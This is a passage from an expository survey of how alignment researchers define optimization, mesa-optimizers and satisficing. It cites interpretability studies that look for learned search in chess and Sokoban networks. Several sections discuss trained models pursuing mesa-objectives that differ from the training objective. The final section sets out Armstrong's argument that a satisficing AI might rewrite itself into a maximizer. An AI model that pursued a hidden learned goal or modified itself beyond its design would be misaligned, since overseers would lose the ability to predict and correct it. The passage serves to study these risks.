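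The post rejects the measure for this reason, although it says the score becomes arbitrarily low. Under the formula above, a terrible enough outcome instead makes the differences among the others negligible, so the score approaches the one that the ranking alone would give. The measure also fails in the case that motivated it. The middle outcome of three should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best, but it scores zero bits whether its utility is 1 or 9, because the worst outcome contributes no surplus.

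If a score for actions is the average of the scores of their possible outcomes, and it always ranks actions as expected utility does, then by the same theorem it must be utility itself, with some choice of zero and unit. Any new quantity must therefore lack at least one of those two properties.

### Wentworth's bits

The alignment researcher John Wentworth found a way to express utility in bits without a default distribution. It relies on an idea from information theory: the most economical code gives an outcome of probability $q$ a description $-\log_2 q$ bits long, so that common outcomes get short descriptions. For a finite set of outcomes, the construction turns a utility function into a probability distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* writes it in base 2:

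$$Q(x) = \frac{2^{U(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{U(y)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 Q(x) = \log_2 \sum_y 2^{U(y)} - U(x)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every outcome. Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and description lengths of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits.

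The equivalence is exact, but its bits are just renamed units of utility. Multiplying the three utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but increases the gap between best and worst from 2 bits to 20. Yudkowsky's bits come from the default distribution and don't change when the utilities are rescaled, so the two figures aren't comparable even though both are in "bits".

### Basins and targets

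In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimization by what a whole system would do from many starting points, instead of scoring a single outcome. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed.

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate $x$, works out the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$, moves a little way downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin is narrower than Flint suggests, though. Overwriting the estimate with a negative number can send the program to −1.41421, and overwriting it with 0 leaves it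 stuck because the slope there is zero.

A building crew in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system, because if somebody removes a wall, the crew rebuilds it. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's measure give different results for a lottery win. Yudkowsky measures improbability, so a win counts as many bits of optimization for a person who wants money. Flint's definition requires robustness, which the draw lacks because it has no tendency to produce the same winner again if someone disturbs the machine.

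Flint also doesn't single out one part of a system as doing the optimizing. A tree grows back after losing a branch, yet it has no separate component that optimizes the rest. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had asked whether a person's liver optimizes their bank balance, since they would earn much less without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the "optimizer" is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. In the terms of conceptual engineering, Flint proposes dropping "optimizer" and keeping "optimizing system".

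### An optimizer as a mathematical function

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, keep "optimizer" but apply it to a mathematical function. Its inputs are a value function $g$ over states of the world, an initial distribution $p$ and a number $k \ge 0$, which they call optimizing power. Its output is a new distribution, $\Omega_k(g,p)$. It must meet four conditions:

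1. When $k = 0$, the distribution remains $p$.
2. The expected value of $g$ never falls as $k$ rises.
3. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability of a state whose value exceeds any given level below the maximum approaches 1.
4. As $k$ grows without limit, the expected value of $g$ approaches its maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent if $g$ is bounded. If $g$ has no upper bound, the fourth condition alone would allow an optimizer that almost always produces worthless states but has a tiny chance of producing ever more valuable ones.

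The paper's main example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's initial probability by $e^{kg(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is the state's value, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The AI system assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1. If all four states start equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer using the system's values raises the probability of a crash from 25% to 31% at $k=1$, 70% at $k=10$ and over 99.99% at $k=100$.

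"Optimizing power" here differs from Yudkowsky's optimization power. On his measure, the crash scores 2 bits because it is the top-ranked of four equally likely states, and no state can score higher, however large $k$ becomes. The scale of $k$ is also arbitrary across optimizers, since Cross and colleagues allow one that jumps straight to the best state as soon as $k$ exceeds zero. In a third usage, Dovetail's *Optimization*, another entry in the group's wiki, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A system that gains 2 bits in a second then has more power than one that gains 2 bits in an hour, though Yudkowsky's formula gives them the same score.

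### Four test cases

The definitions disagree even about very simple systems. Four cases separate them:

- A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Lower is better, and the bottom makes up 1% of the valley's area.
- A cap keeps water in a bottle. Without the cap, the chance that all the water would still be there is 1/1024.
- A hundred gas molecules start in the left half of a box and spread out, which increases their entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with how the gas looks from outside. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 counts as success.
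- A program finds the whole number from 1 to 1024 that minimizes $x^2 - 6x + 10$. It doesn't improve an estimate step by step, but sets the slope, $2x - 6$, to zero and solves for $x = 3$.

| System | Yudkowsky's bits (and the default) | Moves up the ordering, as Altair requires? | Optimizing system for Flint? | Optimizer for Cross and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6.6 (random resting place) | Yes | Yes, a weak one | No |
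| Capped bottle | 10 (no cap) | No | No | No |
| Spreading gas | 0.05 (each molecule in a random half) | Yes, slightly | Barely, if at all | No |
| One-step solver | 10 (random guess) | Yes | Not on a single run | Only if it accepts any value function |

Flint excludes the bottle because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. Altair's definition also excludes the bottle, since the amount of water in it doesn't increase.

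The gas moves towards its target, but a random arrangement of the molecules would hit that target about 96% of the time. Flint says the universe is not an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one, for the same reason, because nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy. Flint doesn't specify how small the target set has to be, which leaves some vagueness. Any optimizing system's tendency towards its target is also temporary. The building crew in its sealed chamber, for example, would eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas.

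The solver is a difficult case for Flint's definition of an optimizing system. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that solves an optimization problem, so the solver counts as one. But if someone alters a number halfway through the calculation, the answer comes out wrong and nothing corrects it. Rerunning the program after every disturbance would make the larger system robust, but the solver alone would still not be an optimizing system. This is a problem if the definition is supposed to cover the ordinary technical use, though a smaller one if it is meant to pick out systems that overcome obstacles.

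Cross and colleagues require their function to work for any value function it receives. This excludes the first three systems, since a ball, for example, rolls downhill whatever anyone values. Flint calls this ability to change targets retargetability and treats it as a feature of some optimizing systems. For Yudkowsky, none of the four systems needs to count as an optimization process, whatever its score, because gravity, rigidity, chance and algebra explain them perfectly well. Dovetail's wiki, by contrast, accepts that simple systems like the ball optimize, and adds that the more interesting optimizers are agents.

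### Whose default?

The ball scores 6.6 bits only if the default ignores gravity. An observer who knows the shape of the valley expects the ball to reach the bottom, and measured against that default it scores zero bits. Altair gives the example of an imaginary foggy planet where space probes keep rolling away from their landing sites and clustering together. The clustering surprises anyone who expects probes to stay where they land, but not someone with a map of the craters.

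In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that whether something is an optimizer, like whether it is an atom, shouldn't depend on what an observer knows. If it did, learning how a system works would make it less of an optimizer, and somebody who knew everything would find no optimizers at all.

Altair gave two replies. The first is that the default describes what would happen if no optimizer were present, so an observer who learns that there is one doesn't have to revise the default. The second is that optimization is a state's movement up an ordering, and the default distribution is needed only to measure how much has occurred. A measure is not a definition, in the same way that objects have lengths but are not defined as things that have length.

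This answers the objection that knowledge makes optimization disappear. The remaining definition is very permissive, though, because any sequence of events moves up some ordering, including one drawn up afterwards to put the actual outcome at the top. Dovetail acknowledges this problem but does not think it serious. A definition still has to rule out such orderings, or at least require people to choose the ordering in advance. And if the amount of optimization depends on the default, so do comparisons between systems. Another reader observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the right default is essentially the whole problem.

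An experimenter can sometimes measure the default by taking the system away and recording what happens. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case where this goes wrong. A good amateur is playing Go, thinking hard about each move. Unknown to the amateur, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start to play badly. Removing the amateur would make their side more likely to win, yet the amateur is plainly not trying to lose. Suppose Shin would win 99% of the time. If the default is what happens without the amateur, a win counts as about 0.01 bits of optimization. If the default is random legal moves, which might win one game in a million, the same win counts as about 20 bits. Removing the amateur brings in Shin, so it doesn't show what would happen without optimization.

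## Must an optimizer search for its answer internally?

Filan's Go player was clearly optimizing, because they compared possible moves before choosing one. Some definitions use this internal process to decide whether a system is an optimizer. These definitions don't need a default distribution, but applying them requires knowing how the system works.

### Search with an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. By this definition, the bottle cap is not an optimizer, but its designer was, because they searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either,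 because they compute a label without searching for one.

The training algorithm that produced the classifier does search, looking through possible parameter settings for the network to find ones that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer and the training objective the base objective. If the model it finds is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, so the two may differ. A mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not a smaller agent hidden inside it.

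The paper also defines a behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Any system has a behavioural objective, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective. The behavioural objective may be trivial, as it is for a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

Suppose developers train a network to find the door in mazes where every door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. When they test it in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it heads for a red object. Its behavioural objective is evidently to reach red things, but it might be comparing routes by how close they get to something red, or it might have a simple reflex of turning towards red. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, says of a similar proposed experiment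 that pursuing the wrong goal would not automatically make the network a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because they expected it to produce coherent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledged that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### Selection and control

The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimizer" for two clusters of processes. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice matters. Natural selection and neural network training are examples. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

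This difference affects how optimization is measured. One can score a selection process in Yudkowsky's bits by comparing its output with a random candidate from the same list, but scoring the missile requires imagining flights that never happened, which again raises the problem of choosing a default.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program exercises control when it plays a game, since it cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many continuations. Engineers also often use selection to design controllers, as when they train a network to steer a robot. A selection process has an element of control too if it chooses carefully which candidate to test next, because it cannot recover the computing time each test uses.

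Demski supposes that the missile tracks its target in a simple model of the world and steers by formula. The 2019 definition requires both an explicitly represented objective and an internal search. The missile would have the objective but do no search, so Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer. Demski doubts that they are right to exclude it, since a learned controller of this kind could pursue the wrong target very effectively.

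Demski tried several ways of drawing a sharp line between selection and control, and found counterexamples to each. One proposed distinction was that every step counts in control, while only the end result counts in selection. But every step also counts in natural selection, since real organisms live and die along the way, and Demski still considered it a clear case of selection. Demski came to suspect the terms might describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

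One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the post and agreed with that suspicion. On this reading, the mesa-objective comes from looking at a model as a selector, and the behavioural objective from looking at it as a controller. The co-author explained that the paper had concentrated on selectors because a selector given a very different input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and would have preferred a purely behavioural definition, since behaviour does the damage, but said the team hadn't managed to find one.

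David Manheim suggested a third category, direct solution, for calculating the best option without looking through alternatives. Rocket engineers might use all three when they solve simplified equations for the basic design constraints, simulate many detailed designs and keep the best, and then build a guidance system to control the flight. The one-step solver that found the minimum of $x^2 - 6x + 10$ by algebra also uses direct solution. A reader asked Manheim whether the category described the problem or the method. It has to describe the method, because a second program could solve the same problem by trying all 1,024 numbers and keeping the best. Both programs always answer 3, but only the second clearly searches, so the 2019 definition distinguishes between two programs with identical behaviour.

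### Working out an answer or reusing a learned one

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), draws a different line. A direct optimizer works out its answer afresh for each problem. If $R(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ in situation $x$, it computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a R(x,a)$$

meaning the answer with the highest score, or as close to it as its computing time allows. (This is unrelated to Manheim's "direct solution", and usually involves search.) An amortized optimizer does its optimizing beforehand. In the simplest case, it starts from $n$ past situations $x_i$ with good answers $a_i$, and fits a function $f_\theta$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, to reproduce them:

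$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,a_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures the error. For a new situation $x$ it then simply outputs $f_{\theta^*}(x)$.

The name comes from spreading the computation used for learning over many answers. If learning takes a million units of computation and each answer then takes 1, while a fresh search takes 101, learning saves as much computation as it used after 10,000 answers. Many game-playing systems combine the two methods, using learned guesses to decide where to search.

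Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to fail differently. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways quite unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer extends the patterns in its training data, so more computing power mostly makes it better at reproducing them. The reward shaped it during training, but it doesn't use the reward when it acts.

One reader of a summary of the post thought a direct optimizer sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The two ideas are close, but a mesa-optimizer must be a product of training, while programmers can write a direct optimizer by hand. Millidge restates the 2019 worry by asking whether training an amortized optimizer might produce a direct optimizer inside it.

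### A human, a thermostat, a chess engine and a network without search

| System | Optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues? | Selection or control? | Direct or amortized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Probably | Control, with selection when planning | Both |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Neither: it applies a fixed rule |
| Chess engine with hand-written search | Yes, but not a mesa-optimizer | Control by means of selection | Direct, often with amortized guesses |
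| Chess network that only applies learned rules of thumb | No | Control | Amortized |

The thermostat meets half of the 2019 definition, since it usually represents its target temperature explicitly. The chess network might beat most people and still not count as an optimizer under that definition, although it could score many bits under the results-based definitions.

Humans are an awkward case because Hubinger and colleagues used them as their main illustration. In their analogy, evolution is a base optimizer that selected for passing on genes but produced brains that pursue other things. When Mikulik asked about this, Hubinger answered that humans probably do count as mesa-optimizers but are "fairly non-central" examples. A bag of heuristics probably wouldn't count unless the heuristics guided some kind of planning. Millidge points to cognitive science research suggesting that people act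 largely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, went further and argued that if "mesa-optimizer" doesn't describe humans, it is the wrong concept for the danger. Shah's main concern was that a trained model might act as if it had a goal different from the training objective, whether or not it searched. But Shah thought most people who read the 2019 paper came away worrying about a model with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Mikulik, who helped define "mesa-optimizer", admitted to usually having Shah's broader case in mind when using the word, although the definition covers only the narrower one.

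### Looking for search in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network has 15 layers and processes each position once before suggesting a move. It learned by imitating the results of tree search, which makes it a clear case of amortized optimization. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the tree search switched off to find out whether it had also learned to look ahead or relied entirely on rules of thumb.

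They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each has a single winning move, followed by the opponent's reply and then the player's next move, which they call the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first. They tested this in three ways:

- They took the network's internal values for one square and replaced them with values from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role reduced the log odds by only 0.55.
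- They found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a probe, a simple model that reads information out of a network's internal values, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% when they applied the method to a network with random parameters.

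This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions with one best line. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing different lines, and they did not test whether the network does this. Their result therefore doesn't show that the network meets the 2019 definition.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, then looked for signs that the network compares lines of play. Cruz used 609 puzzles, focusing on ones with two about equally good lines, where the network gave each line a probability of around one half. Interfering with the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it were comparing them. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although they were weak by then. The results suggest that the network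 selects between at least two candidates, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching and did not identify an objective on which the network scores the lines.

Millidge predicted that networks which process each input in a fixed number of steps would have difficulty containing a powerful direct optimizer. A reader objected that nobody knows what such an optimizer requires. Leela's network does some look-ahead with 15 layers, but only a few moves along one or two lines, which is far from a powerful search.

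A network may compute the right answer without using it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, after each layer, the move that Leela's network would have chosen. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

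Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to favor safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal values so that the opponent's threats counted less, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The training objective did not cause these errors, because the search that generates Leela's training data put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move when run on the same positions.

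This weakens an inference that makes the 2019 definition attractive. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer's behaviour follows from its mesa-objective because its search produces the output. In Leela, a look-ahead mechanism influences the output but does not always determine it. An investigator who finds search inside a network still has to check how much of the network's behaviour the search controls.

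### Looking for search in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A type of recurrent network that updates its internal memory several times before each move learns to play the game very well by trial and error. Its designers give it neither a planner nor an explicit model of the game.

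Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They used probes on the memory of an agent's network to read where the agent was going to walk and which way it would push each box. The decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

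To test whether these routes guide the network's actions, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and altered the network's memory to favour the long one. The network took the long path 90–99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered, compared with roughly 30% for random alterations of similar size. In another 200 levels, with a short and a long route for a box, the alterations succeeded 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random ones. These figures strongly support the third condition. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative, and comes mainly from examples of it abandoning bad routes.

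Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network but separated planning from search. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and altering it changed what the network did. Giving the network six extra computation steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. But they could not find several plans held at once or a value attached to each, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

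A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, announced that the same network was a mesa-optimizer. All four authors had worked on the 2024 paper. This time they examined the network's weights directly and traced much of the mechanism:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends the routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
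3. Where a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

They identified 59 channels, or layers of the network's internal map, that store these routes. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%.

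The researchers changed their verdict partly because they had since seen two routes compete, which they had not in 2024. The change also depends on what counts as an explicit objective. In 2025 they treat the strength of a route's signal as a learned estimate of the route's value. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but signal strength does not record a route's length, so the estimate differs from the reward. The network still tends to choose short routes, but only because they connect the box and the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

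So the network fits Demski's description of a controller that uses selection, and it seems to contain direct optimization, since it improves its answer when it has more time to compute. It is less clear whether it satisfies the 2019 definition. It generates and compares candidates, but no score that it represents includes the shortness of the route, which is part of what it optimizes. Someone could accept all the measurements and still deny that its objective is explicit, but that disagreement would be largely about words.

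### Language models

Language models are harder to analyze than game networks because they are larger and do many more things. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues partly decoded a language model's future words from its internal values at earlier words. This resembles the third-move probe, but Pal and colleagues did not focus on whether the information influences the model's next word. Other researchers have argued that language models perform a form of linear regression on examples in their input, and so minimize an error internally. Taufeeque and colleagues accept this as a possible case of mesa-optimization but not of agentic behaviour. In 2025 they considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

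Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, raise a further problem for the word "internally". Sandmann and colleagues describe this process as a search through possible chains of thought, in which the language model proposes the next step. If a model writes down three plans, scores them against a stated goal and carries out the best, the model and its text together appear to satisfy the 2019 definition, even if no single pass through the network does. The definition doesn't specify whether the system is one pass or the whole process, so anyone applying it to a language model has to say which they mean.

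## What does it mean to satisfice?

An agent that searches for good options needs a rule for when to stop. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed stopping at the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. People worried about AI systems that pursue a goal without limit later adopted the word, since a system that settles for "good enough" sounds safer. But they have used it for several kinds of agent, including some that would give up a guaranteed payoff for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

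### Simon's stopping rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the economists' picture of a rational person who knows the options, ranks every outcome and calculates which option does best. He saw no evidence that anyone can do this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that people instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes.

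Someone selling a house might consider any offer of at least $15,000 satisfactory. One could object that $16,000 and $25,000 would then both be satisfactory, yet a rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's main answer was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. If the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, "take the first satisfactory one" is a definite policy, and not obviously a bad one.

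The rule can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which there were about $10^{24}$ legal lines of play sixteen moves deep. He looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

The aspiration level changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search tends to end with something acceptable. A more persistent searcher might keep the level where it is and look for options it had not considered.

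When an option has several possible outcomes, the 1955 rule requires all of them to be satisfactory. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* also listed a weaker rule, which requires only that the expected payoff reach the aspiration level. The published article omitted it. If the aspiration level is 9, an option with equal chances of yielding 0 or 20 passes the weaker rule because its expected payoff is 10, but it fails the 1955 rule because it could yield 0.

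Simon also worked out how an optimizing seller would set the acceptance price. Each day, it should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which brings in $16,000 on average, so the acceptance price on the second day is $16,000. With that acceptance price, a seller who reaches the second day can expect to get $17,333, so this is the acceptance price on the first day.

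This seller also takes the first offer that reaches a threshold, but can calculate the threshold only by knowing how likely each future offer is. Simon's seller doesn't know these probabilities. They start with a high price, see what offers come in, and adjust.

### Knowingly taking less than the best

Simon's seller never turns down a better offer that is still available. The philosopher Michael Slote used "satisficing" for something more controversial. He argued that it can be reasonable to choose an option that is good enough while knowing that a better one is available.

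"Good enough" is ambiguous. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2014) distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, which requires an outcome above a fixed threshold, from comparative satisficing, which requires one reasonably close to the best available. If the threshold is 9 and the best available outcome is worth 1,000, an outcome worth 10 is good enough only in the absolute sense. Comparative satisficing would hardly restrain a very capable AI system, because the standard rises with the best outcome the system can achieve.

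Critics say that knowingly taking less is either unreasonable or really a form of maximizing. *Acting and satisficing*, by Tenenbaum, illustrates the dilemma with another house sale. It seems fine to accept $150,000 even if holding out would probably bring more. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, and nothing else distinguishes them, taking the lower one is plainly irrational. So the seller in the original case needs some reason to accept $150,000 besides its being good enough. One such reason is avoiding a long and anxious wait. A maximizer can weigh that wait against the extra money, in which case the seller satisfices on price but maximizes overall.

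*We Are Optimizers* treats an example from the philosopher Greenspan the same way. A traveller on the Italian Riviera would be happier in Rome but is content to stay. Suppose seven days of holiday remain, a day is worth 12 in Rome and 10 on the Riviera, and the journey takes a day and causes hassle worth −2. Going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70. With slightly more hassle, staying would be the best choice, so an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether the traveller is satisficing.

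Even defenders of satisficing often accept that it needs a further reason. In *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), Philip Pettit holds that there can be good reasons to prefer a satisficing policy, but that it is irrational without one. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, suspects that defenders and critics are partly arguing about different things. People who want as much of some good as they can get may still take less of it, perhaps because getting more would violate somebody's rights or hurt their family. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization, and most philosophers allow it. Satisficing in Tucker's stricter sense means aiming at a good-enough amount purely for its own sake, with no competing consideration. The standard arguments for satisficing support motivated submaximization, while the standard objections are to the stricter kind. Tucker concludes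 that there is currently no good argument for or against satisficing in the strict sense.

Tenenbaum defends satisficing on the grounds that many goals are vague and take a long time to achieve. Somebody who wants to run a marathon one day may have no exact deadline or finishing time in mind. Tenenbaum argues that such a person cannot maximize, because the goal does not determine what the maximum would be, and so has to settle for doing enough. This defence doesn't rely on costs or on the limits of human thinking.

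Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, stays closer to Simon and treats satisficing and optimizing as different rules for ending a search. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while an optimizer looks until the line ends or time runs out and then picks the best. One of Schmidtz's acquaintances listed the features he wanted in a house, decided to buy the first house with 85% of them, and bought the first one he saw.

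Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation. A person who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by thirty can be a satisficer, though an immoderate one. Similarly, calling an AI system a satisficer does not imply that its target is modest.

### Four senses in alignment debates

Alignment researchers often imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, each worth one unit of utility. If its aspiration level is 9, "satisficer" could mean at least four things:

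- A threshold satisficer accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 9. Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a blog post, uses the word in this sense.
- A capped maximizer maximizes expected utility, but paperclips after the ninth add nothing to its utility.
- A stopping maximizer maximizes until it meets some criterion, such as the existence of nine paperclips, and then stops. One of Armstrong's readers used "satisficing" this way, while admitting that it might not be quite the right word.
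- A cost-sensitive searcher stops when further search would cost more than it can expect to gain.

People easily confuse the threshold satisficer with the capped maximizer, because both seem to want nine paperclips and no more. Another reader separated them by writing down what each one scores:

$$\min(E[U],\,9) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[\min(U,\,9)]$$

Here $U$ is the number of paperclips and $E$ is the expected value. The threshold satisficer, on the left, averages first and then applies the limit, while the capped maximizer, on the right, limits each outcome before averaging.

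Suppose the machine can either make nine paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips and otherwise none. The gamble's expected number of paperclips is $10^{-100} \times 10^{101} = 10$. Since this exceeds 9, the threshold satisficer finds the gamble just as acceptable as the certain nine, although it would almost surely end up with nothing. The capped maximizer counts the prize as only 9, so it values the gamble at $9 \times 10^{-100}$ and takes the certain nine.

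The threshold satisficer behaves better than the capped maximizer in an example of Armstrong's. Once the satisficer is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is enough to satisfy it. The maximizer's utility is capped at 9, so its expected utility in the same situation is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It can still gain by becoming more certain, and Armstrong worries that it would count its paperclips obsessively.

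Readers of the post sometimes confused the two senses. One claimed that a satisficer would definitely prefer twenty certain paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number. That is true of a capped maximizer, but as another participant replied, both options meet Armstrong's threshold, so a threshold satisficer could choose either.

The stopping maximizer's behaviour depends on how it pursues the goal before it stops. If it maximizes the expected number of paperclips, it takes the gamble, which yields 10 on average rather than 9. If it maximizes the chance of meeting its criterion, it makes the nine paperclips. A reader who favoured this sense of "satisfice" added that people usually want to be satisfied quickly. Someone replied that an agent built to finish as soon as possible is also a maximizer, because it minimizes time.

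Schmidtz gives a formula for the cost-sensitive searcher. Let $p$ be the chance of finding something better, $g$ the gain from finding it, and $c$ the cost of looking. The agent stops when

$$p\,g - c < 0$$

With a 10% chance ($p$) of an improvement worth 20 ($g$), the expected gain is 2. The agent stops if the cost of the next search ($c$) is 3 and continues if it is 1. Schmidtz calls this a subtle kind of optimizing, since a satisficer would stop because the current option is good enough, without needing to know $p$, $g$ or $c$. Simon similarly wrote in 1955 that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people could measure these costs, but that in general they can't. Satisficing in this sense is also unlikely to restrain AI systems much, because cheaper computing lowers $c$ and prolongs the search.

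| Agent | The gamble or nine for certain? | Content with a 90% chance of having made ten? | Has nine: takes a free tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold satisficer | Either | Yes | Perhaps |
| Capped maximizer | Nine for certain | No | Perhaps |
| Stopping maximizer | Depends on what it maximizes before stopping | Depends on the criterion | No |
| Cost-sensitive searcher | The gamble | Only if improving on it costs too much | Yes |

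### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong saw some appeal in a threshold satisficer, which wouldn't try to squeeze every last paperclip out of the universe. But Armstrong argued that one able to rewrite itself might not stay that way:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge as with an otherwise equivalent satisficer, unless other agents penalize maximizers.
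3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and carrying out the strategy in that form.
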